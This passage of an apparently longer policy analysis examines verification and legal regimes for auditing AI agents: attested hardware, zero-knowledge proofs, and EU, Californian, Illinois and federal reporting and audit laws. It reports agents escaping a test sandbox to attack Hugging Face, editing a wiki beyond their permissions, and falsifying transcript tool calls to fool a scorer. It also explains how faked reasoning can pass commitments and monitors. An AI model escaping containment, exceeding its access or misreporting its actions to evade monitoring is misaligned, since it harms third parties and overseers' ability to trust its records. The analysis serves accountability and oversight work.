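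*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, by several of CoIn's designers, proposes a three-layer framework that could accommodate all these methods. In the bottom layer, the creator runs the model and its tools, and in the middle layer, the creator commits to a record of what they did. In the top layer, an auditor answers customers' questions using the commitments, estimates of normal usage and tests of the model's behaviour. In designing the framework, Sun and colleagues assumed that creators would not fully disclose their hidden operations.

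The framework divides the work sensibly, but it is only a proposal. Its weakest point is the step from the bottom layer to the middle one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if the creator adds fake reasoning before committing to the record, the commitment will still be valid. An auditor therefore needs evidence about how the model produced the text.

### Certifying which model and monitor ran

Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs could both provide such evidence. Attested hardware is a processor with a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. The table shows what each could add to a lodged hash tree.

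| Claim about an agent run | Hash tree alone | With attested hardware | With a zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the log after the commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A particular model wrote the reasoning | No | Yes, if the model runs in the sealed area | Yes, in principle |
| A monitor checked each action before it went out | No | Yes, if every action has to pass the monitor | Only what score the monitor gives, not when it ran |
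| The creator ran no other agents | No | No | No |
| The reasoning states the agent's real motive | No | No | No |

When a program starts in the sealed area, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. If the program includes the model's weights, the outsider learns whether the model that made the booking is the one evaluators tested, without seeing the weights.

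To certify the monitor, the creator could put it in the sealed area with the agent's model and write the software so that no tool call leaves until the monitor has scored it. The chip's signature would then cover the monitor, its instructions and the score at which it blocks an action. The same software could log each call as it leaves, in a record the agent can't alter. The results of those calls would still come from outside the sealed area, so a compromised computer could send back false ones.

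A hash identifies a program but does not show that the program works well. An evaluator bound by confidentiality terms has to read the software and test the monitor. Outsiders can then confirm for every run that the creator used the version the evaluator approved.

The software also has to run the model inside the sealed area. Hoque and colleagues consider a less demanding design in which the hardware only counts tokens and signs a receipt. That would settle disputes about how to count visible text, but a creator could feed the counter fake reasoning and get a valid receipt for it.

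Sun and colleagues say modern attested hardware reduces computing speed by less than 3 per cent, though they cite no measurement. At 3 per cent, a creator that needs 1,000 processors would have to buy about 31 more. It would also need suitable chips throughout its data centres and a common standard for checking their signatures. Outsiders would have to trust the chips' manufacturer instead of the creator.

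Zero-knowledge proofs do not require that trust. Kroll and colleagues describe a decision-maker who commits separately to a policy, to the inputs in one case and to the outcome, then proves that the policy turns those inputs into that outcome. For the booking agent, the policy would be the model's weights, the inputs would be the instructions and the tenant's message, and the outcome would be the reasoning and the tick. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the weights, the inputs or the outcome.

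Such proofs are harder because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random. Kroll and colleagues suggest calculating all of a program's random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the run exactly. But a creator that chooses the seed could rerun the model until it ticked the box for an innocent-sounding reason, and then prove facts about that run. So the seed has to come from someone else, or the creator has to commit to it before the run.

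The creator could use the same method to prove that its monitor gives every action in a committed log a score under 30. But the creator could produce that proof months later, so it would not show that the monitor was switched on when the agent acted.

The main obstacle is the amount of calculation. A model with 100 billion weights typically performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning take about 200 trillion, and the proof has to cover all of them. Producing a proof normally takes far more computing than the original calculation. Hoque and colleagues discuss such proofs as a possible defence but did not build one, and they list the computation needed at scale as an unsolved problem. *NovaFabric* (2026) mentions earlier work that proved the results of model evaluations without revealing the weights. A creator could reuse the proof of one evaluation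 result for every customer, but would need a new proof for each booking.

Compliance with simple rules is much easier to prove. A creator could prove that the sum of a few committed payments is within an agent's spending limit without revealing any of the payments. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a comparable system for secret surveillance orders in the United States. In that system, judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they do, prove that their actions are consistent with one another and calculate joint statistics without pooling their data. Its designers report that the cryptography runs efficiently.

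For the reasoning, rerunning the model may be more practical than proving the whole calculation. Hoque and colleagues list re-execution by a third party as another source of independent evidence. An evaluator inside the company could pick committed transcripts at random and use the model to calculate how likely it was to generate each token. This is much faster than regenerating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Reasoning from a different model would probably contain many tokens that this one rarely produces. This check might miss a careful edit of a few words, so the evaluator would also need the seed to repeat the run exactly.

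## Legal duties to record, report and submit to audit

An evaluator can check a transcript only if the creator has kept it and gives the evaluator access. In 2026, OpenAI did both voluntarily after the attack on Hugging Face, and the White House Accord added no legal duty. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have begun to require parts of this.

The European rules require certain AI systems to produce logs, which authorities can request. The American rules require creators to report their precautions and worst incidents, but not to keep the transcripts behind those reports. The attack on Hugging Face is a good case for examining both approaches because OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack, Hugging Face was not part of the test, and nobody was injured.

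### Logs for high-risk systems in Europe

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The legal category "high-risk" includes systems that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An assistant that books boiler repairs would not normally qualify.

The article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system and help companies monitor it once it is in use. For most systems it does not list what a log must contain, so it leaves open whether a chain of thought counts as an event.

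The reasoning before a harmful action is often the best evidence that a system is dangerous, which is a good argument for logging it. But a company could argue that inputs, outputs and tool calls are enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that companies usually log these, along with timestamps, model versions and errors. The paper argues that such logs are inadequate where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. In the boiler case, a fuller log might show who told the agent to take the earliest appointment and whether anyone reviewed its bookings.

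Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the business that puts it on the market, to keep these logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers must normally keep them for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. Six months would have been long enough to preserve the evidence in Australia, where OpenAI's email arrived after twelve weeks.

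Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep only the logs it controls, so it may not require anyone to keep a readable copy of hidden reasoning. Suppose a recruitment company uses a closed model to build a system that ranks applicants. The company is the provider of the high-risk system, but it holds at most an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The model's creator can read the reasoning, but Article 19 does not apply to it here because it provides only the underlying model.

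Authorities can demand the logs if they give reasons. These articles give rejected applicants and other affected outsiders no right to read the logs.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

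The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and these rules apply directly to the creator. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month.

Article 91 allows the Commission to ask a creator for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. This wording is broad enough to include transcripts, though the article does not mention them. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a Europe-wide risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code.

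A creator that refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a creator with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Article 78 protects the creator's secrets by requiring officials to request only the data they strictly need, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and delete the data when they no longer need it. European law therefore restricts what inspectors may do with a commercially secret record, but doesn't let the creator withhold it from them because it is secret.

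Article 55 also requires creators of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice for these creators sets more precise deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. For high-risk systems, Article 73 normally allows no more than 15 days, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of infrastructure.

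It is doubtful whether any of these duties apply to a model that its creator has tested but not released. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, so their escape does not fit that definition well. The training run that reached the Australian Medicare portal fits better, because OpenAI had deliberately put that model to work on the live web.

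There is also an argument for covering unreleased models, because Article 55 requires creators to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But the duty applies to creators of models on the European market, and a creator might never release the research model that caused the harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if the creator already sold the same model in Europe or later released a version of it.

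### What California counts as an incident

California's SB 53 covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whether or not its creator has released it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Creators with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

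A creator must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the creator must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of what happened in 2026. Someone gaining access to a model's weights, or the creator losing control of a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its creator to get round controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

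Jonathan Snow, a senior official of the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the escapes Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either.

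Snow was right about the categories that require injury or catastrophic damage, but the deception category is harder to dismiss. The agents in the July attack falsified tool calls in their own transcripts to try to fool a scorer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published that evidence. OpenAI could still reply that the cases the researchers found were small trials aimed at a scorer that did not exist, and do not show a greater risk of mass casualties. Both readings are reasonable, and under SB 53 the creator chooses between them first.

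Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but Hugging Face could hardly have done so in July. A report has to explain why the incident qualifies, and the company did not yet know whose model had broken in or whether the model was large enough for the law to apply.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, traces the gap to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom later signed the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both bills, says the veto was a mistake.

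SB 53 does give smaller victims a way to contact a model's creator, because the creator must publish one when it releases a new model. The heating firm could use this contact channel once it knew whose model had made the false booking, but the creator does not have to reply or look up the transcript.

### A short and plain statement

When an incident qualifies, the report to the Office of Emergency Services gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the creator was using the model internally. The office does not receive the transcript, and SB 53's reporting rules give it no right to ask for the records behind the statement.

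If the attack on Hugging Face had qualified, OpenAI could have reported that models in an internal security test had left their environment and entered another company's systems between 9 and 13 July. That statement would have been short, plain and true, but it would have omitted that about 700 agents took part, that many recognised the attack was outside their task, and that some had falsified their transcripts.

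An early report can also be wrong. One filed on 21 July would probably have repeated OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive, which the transcripts later gave reason to doubt. SB 53 allows but does not require a creator to amend its report when it learns more. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the creator made them reasonably and in good faith.

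The main objection to relying on summaries is that a creator can write an honest one and still leave out the detail that an expert reader would have recognised as important. The agency has nothing to compare the summary with, so it is in much the same position as a deployer who reads a summary of a chain of thought.

The public learns even less, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. According to CalMatters (2025), the state can share them with legislators and the governor, but passages that the company calls trade secrets may be removed. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. If only one creator has had a serious incident that year, readers may learn little even from the totals, because the office would have to avoid identifying the company.

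The rules on secrecy are better for documents that creators publish themselves. A creator may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text of redacted passages for five years, though nobody outside the company automatically gets to compare it with the published version. The five-year rule covers only those passages, and SB 53 does not require a creator to keep transcripts of its test runs.

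A large creator that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company at the revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### Annual audits in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of all three as substantially the same. Both newer laws shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some Illinois duties start a year later.

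Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the 72 hours also begin at a different point, when the creator learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under California's wording, a creator might say it discovered an incident only when its investigation finished. In Illinois, staff who had seen strong evidence could not wait for the final analysis. Neither rule helps if the evidence is in a log that nobody has read.

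The main innovation in Illinois's law is a compulsory audit. From 2028, every creator with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither final law included the requirement.

The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the creator has published. The creator may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, much as OpenAI did with the researchers in July. The creator may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define financial interest, so a court might have to decide whether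 a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic counts as one.

The auditor's access to transcripts depends on what the audit covers, which is whether the creator has followed its own framework and met the related publication duties. If the framework promises that a monitor will check every test run, the auditor has a good argument for reading a sample of transcripts and alarms. A creator that has promised only "appropriate monitoring" is easier to audit and more likely to pass, because it can argue that a description of its system is enough.

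The audit also does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the law. An auditor may still discover an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the creator identifies and responds to incidents.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the creator must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the redactions still apply if it requests access to the report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore have to rely on a text edited by the company they supervise, even though the auditor may have read everything. The creator must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years, which preserves the report for a later investigation.

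Illinois also protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The protection does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, could not rely on it for those conversations. The law would protect him if he took the same concern to the attorney general.

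A creator that breaks the Illinois law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, an affected outsider cannot sue under the law. Creators must register with the state and name contacts for officials, but the public list of registered companies will omit those contacts.

California has since taken a different approach to auditing with SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026. The law creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, these organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. An earlier version described by the California State Assembly would have created a special commission to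 write the standards, but the signed law puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor and harder for a company to present a friendly consultant as one. But a creator can decline an assessment under SB 813.

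### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. Representatives of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. In September the bill was still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats much of California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury. A creator would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a model or any unauthorised access to its weights. As the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of the four kinds of incident would be reportable even without harm.

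The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify, since the agents broke out of their environment and into another company's systems. Lesser cases are harder to judge because the bill does not define loss of control. For example, OpenAI's agents edited the German wiki from an environment that was supposed to let them read websites but not change them. A regulator could reasonably consider that a loss of control, but the creator might argue that the test was just badly configured.

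The bill would also give the government a way to obtain the transcripts. It would apply to creators that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain a verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess it at least every six months. The assessments would include models the company uses only internally.

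After an incident like the one in July, the creator would report it to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, who would order a special assessment. The verification organisation would then request the transcripts, and the creator would have to provide the unredacted records that are reasonably necessary. The organisation would send its report to the creator and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the creator could not edit it first. The Under Secretary could then ask for the supporting materials, including any transcripts the organisation had relied on. Both the creator and the organisation would have to keep those materials for at least five years.

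The creator could impose only narrow confidentiality rules on the organisation, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access. The public would get a redacted version. If a federal or participating state official thought the creator had removed too much, the Under Secretary would compare the versions and decide within 30 days whether the redactions were justified. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, METR can publicly object to a redaction, but nobody can overrule Anthropic.

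This arrangement is the most complete in the five laws and bills, but it depends heavily on one official, the Under Secretary, who would license the verification organisations, set their minimum standards, order special assessments and settle disputes over redactions. An official who was close to the industry, or had too few staff, could leave most of these powers unused. The organisations would also still work for the creators that hired them, although Commerce could revoke their licences.

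The bill's sponsors also want to replace a patchwork of state rules with a single national standard, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause in an earlier draft that restricted state laws for three years. Replacing state rules with a national standard would benefit outsiders if Congress kept the bill's powers of access, but would leave them worse off if Congress weakened those powers and still prevented Illinois from requiring audits.

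### The July attack under each law

The table applies all five to the attack on Hugging Face, as if each were in force and covered OpenAI. It lists the deadlines that would apply if the attack qualified.

| Law or bill | Status | Would OpenAI have to tell anyone? | Deadline | Could that body read the transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force | Doubtful for an unreleased model | Without undue delay; five days under the voluntary code | Yes, if the Act covers the model |
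| California SB 53 | In force | No, according to a state official | 15 days after discovery | No right to them in the reporting rules |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | Probably not from the report alone |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Probably not | 72 hours after learning enough facts | No, though an auditor might |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Yes | 72 hours after learning enough facts | Yes, through a special assessment |

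The deadlines would have made little difference in this case. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and went public the next day. A 72-hour rule would have given it until 23 July, and California's rule until 4 August. The delay that hurt Hugging Face came earlier, before OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own.

A reporting duty would matter more for incidents that a creator has noticed but would rather not disclose. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in an interview quoted in The Indian Express that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

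None of the incident-reporting duties in the table requires the creator to tell the victim. Even under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare incident to the Department of Commerce on time and still left the Australian government uninformed for twelve weeks. The department might have passed the report on, but the bill's reporting rules would not have required it to. Legislators could close this gap by adding a sentence that requires the creator to notify any victim it can identify at the same time as the authorities.

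### How much to fix in advance

Creators prefer laws that set a goal and let each company decide how to reach it. Their argument is reasonable because the technology changes faster than legislation. A law written in 2025 might have required creators to keep every chain of thought in order to preserve evidence. GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor, so the same law would preserve much less evidence in 2026. Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing any text.

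A strict duty to hand over reasoning could also make cheating by models harder to detect. A creator that could be fined for what a regulator finds in its models' reasoning has a reason to train them to write more acceptable reasoning. Such training had that effect in OpenAI's experiment. A law that gives inspectors access to the chain of thought should therefore also let them check how the creator trained the models to write it.

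These are arguments against fixing technical details in a statute, but they do not justify letting creators decide what to keep and who may read it. A law could require a creator to preserve the complete record of a run for a set period, in whatever form the model produces it, and leave the details to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and review them every year, so a creator could not pass its audit by promising very little.

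In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require creators to monitor models during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the edits to the German wiki, because anyone could read the pages the agents tampered with. A duty to monitor would not by itself require creators to let anyone else inspect the results.

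California may go further. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of creators and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The state presented them as a way to close a gap in federal oversight.

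## Opening the records after harm

Incident-reporting laws determine what a creator must send to the authorities. Someone an agent has harmed can also try to get the records directly, using legal tools much older than AI agents. For example, the heating firm might trace the false booking to the housing association and want to read the reasoning that came before the tick.

The firm first sends a letter asking the association and the creator to preserve the record and suspend routine deletion. If the reasoning is stored in an encrypted block, the association has to keep the block and the creator the key.

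The firm then needs someone with the power to demand the record, so it brings a claim in court or complains to an authority that can open an inquiry. If it doesn't yet know whose agent made the booking, it can ask an English court for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes a third party identify a suspected wrongdoer. The third party could be the cloud company whose address appears in the firm's server log. The order is named after a 1974 case in which customs officials had to give a patent owner the names of those importing its patented chemical.

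Next, the court or authority orders the association or the creator to disclose the relevant part of the record. If that part contains secrets, a judge may read it privately first, or let only the firm's lawyers and experts see it.

If the record no longer exists, the consequences depend on why. In American federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to keep electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails and the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. To tell the jury to assume that the lost record was unfavourable to that party, the judge must first find that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

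All this would cost the heating firm far more than a wasted visit. Forced disclosure is mainly useful to people with serious injuries, large companies and public authorities.

### Letters and subpoenas to OpenAI

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, 13 days after the company disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The group, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material, including records of earlier intrusions, safety concerns about testing, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. The officials warned that a court could penalise OpenAI if it lost the material.

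Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, calls the states' letter formal legal notice. The letter did not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but OpenAI could hardly claim later that it had not expected a lawsuit. The request also covered everything relating to the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. If "everything" includes the model itself, OpenAI would take a serious legal risk by deleting it, and an investigator might still be able to run it one day. The letter came too late to preserve the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July when it reinstalled its software store.

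On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. In *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the state demands all documents relating to the attack and to the testing that led to it, and defines "document" broadly enough to cover transcripts with raw reasoning. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to state who destroyed it, when, how and why. The company may black out legally privileged material, such as advice from its lawyers, but has to list every passage it withholds. The instructions make no exception for trade secrets.

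Alabama's standard format shows how poorly such demands fit AI agents. The state asked for searchable text and page images of 8.5 by 11 inches, with at most 1,000 images to a folder. At 500 words a page, a transcript of two million tokens would fill about 3,000 pages, so 1,300 such transcripts would need 3.9 million images in 3,900 folders. The two sides can agree on another format, but the state's lawyers would still have to find the important passages, which the METR and Redwood researchers could do only with the help of AI.

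California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena around 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His investigation shows that an incident can lead to a compulsory demand for information even if it falls outside a reporting law, as another state office said this one did. Bonta also maintains that creators have a legal duty to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during pre-release testing.

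The table compares these steps with three other inquiries. It lists each body's general powers, whether or not the body has used them against OpenAI.

| Body | Action in 2026 | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Letter of 3 August | Nothing through the letter itself | A state needs a subpoena or lawsuit to go further |
| Attorneys general of Alabama and California | Subpoenas | Documents and answers | OpenAI can ask a court to narrow the demands |
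| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Industry-wide probe | Documents, written answers and testimony | It may not normally publish trade secrets |
| US Senate subcommittee | Hearing on 30 September | Documents and testimony, if senators authorise a subpoena | Depends on political support |
| Australian Parliament | Hearing in October | Documents and testimony | Hard to enforce against people abroad |

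The FTC's probe, which Tom's Guide mentions, could help compare companies because the agency can ask them all the same questions. METR has had to negotiate with each one separately.

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate by invitation and argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Senators could probably subpoena the private report that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI, including its unpublished passages of raw reasoning, because a confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from a subpoena. They could then publish it. This would get the evidence quickly, but after one such subpoena, few companies would let METR read their transcripts voluntarily.

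Australia's Parliament can treat a refusal to produce documents as contempt. The maximum fine for a company is A$25,000, which would be negligible for OpenAI, but a public refusal might hurt its chances of selling to the Australian government.

### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give injured people a stronger right to evidence. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects, even if they were not negligent. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

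Suppose a tenant tells her housing association's AI maintenance agent that her boiler smells of fumes. The agent books a routine visit for the following week, and two days later she is in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. She has her message, the booking and her medical records, but she can't tell from them whether the agent ignored the warning or the housing association had instructed it to avoid emergency call-outs.

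The tenant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls the new right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than injured people do. Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also restrict access to trade secrets and require the defendant to present complicated digital evidence in an understandable form.

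If the defendant does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. The tenant must also show that the defect caused her injury. The court may presume this too if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the causal link is likely.

This is a better remedy for missing evidence than the American rule, because the tenant does not have to prove that anyone meant to hide the record. But the directive contains no general duty to keep transcripts. A creator that deleted the transcript after 30 days under its normal policy could argue that it has no such evidence at its disposal, so it has not failed to disclose any. A court might refuse to let a company benefit from its own deletion, but national courts will have to decide. The tenant would be wise to ask the creator to preserve the transcript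 while she is still in hospital.

She may also have to work out whom to sue. The association controls the instructions, but a court could treat the creator's model as a defective component. If each blames the other, she needs the instructions from the association and the transcript from the creator.

The directive would not help the heating firm, Hugging Face or the Australian agency, because only individuals can claim. Even a self-employed heating engineer could not claim for a wasted trip, because the directive covers injuries, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost income alone. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market, which would probably protect OpenAI in the case of its research model. Victims who cannot use the directive have to rely on ordinary national law, where rights to evidence vary widely.

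### When a company claims a trade secret

A woman in Austria, known in the court papers as CK, could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and concluded that she might not be able to pay. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company cited trade secrets.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case, C-203/22, that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation and challenge the decision.

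The court accepted that trade secrets matter. But datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that a company relying on them must give the allegedly protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that national law cannot automatically deny access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

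This is a sensible procedure for an agent's reasoning. Suppose the housing association also lets an agent reject applications for flats on its own. An applicant asks why it rejected her, and the association replies that the agent's reasoning is secret. An official could read the reasoning, find that the agent had confused her with another person, and show her only that passage.

The association probably does not have the trace, but it has the duty to explain because it is the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use her data. It can't give an authority a trace that only the creator can read, so it would need a contract that lets it obtain the trace in such cases. The authority would also have to consider whether the trace is faithful, because CK's right concerns the procedure that was actually applied.

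Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the ruling does not settle when and how companies should consult the authority, and that it gives authorities more work. The ruling covers only personal data and automated decisions with serious effects on an individual. The heating firm has no right of access under it, and a lost appointment would probably not be serious enough anyway.

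### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The general duty to keep new logs lasted until 26 September, so for more than four months, millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit could not get their private conversations fully erased.

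In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had agreed to the size of the sample but wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' works. It said more than 99.99 per cent were unrelated to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. Judge Wang considered the others relevant too, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people use ChatGPT in general.

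District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of conversations, the company was removing identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the sample and for what purpose. These are substantial safeguards, though people often mention things that identify them even without a name.

The judges' decision not to let OpenAI choose the records also matters for agents. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR and Redwood missed most of the relevant activity, even though the company was cooperating. A large random sample avoids this problem when the goal is to measure how often something happens.

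Preserving every record is much harder to justify when a complaint concerns one event. If the heating firm has a run number, the creator can keep that run's transcript and delete the others on schedule. Good identifiers would therefore protect users' privacy as well as help victims. The copyright order covered users' messages and ChatGPT's answers, so it did not settle whether a court would treat hidden reasoning the same way. The argument that such reasoning is relevant would be at least as strong in a case about why an agent acted.

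### The crash data Tesla could not find

A disclosure order achieves little if the company says it has no such record and nobody can check. This happened in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about a crash in Florida in April 2019. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

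Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. The victims' lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered the deleted copy from the car's computer and found evidence that the upload had succeeded. Tesla later found the file on its own servers. Its lawyers blamed the failure on clumsiness and denied any attempt to hide evidence.

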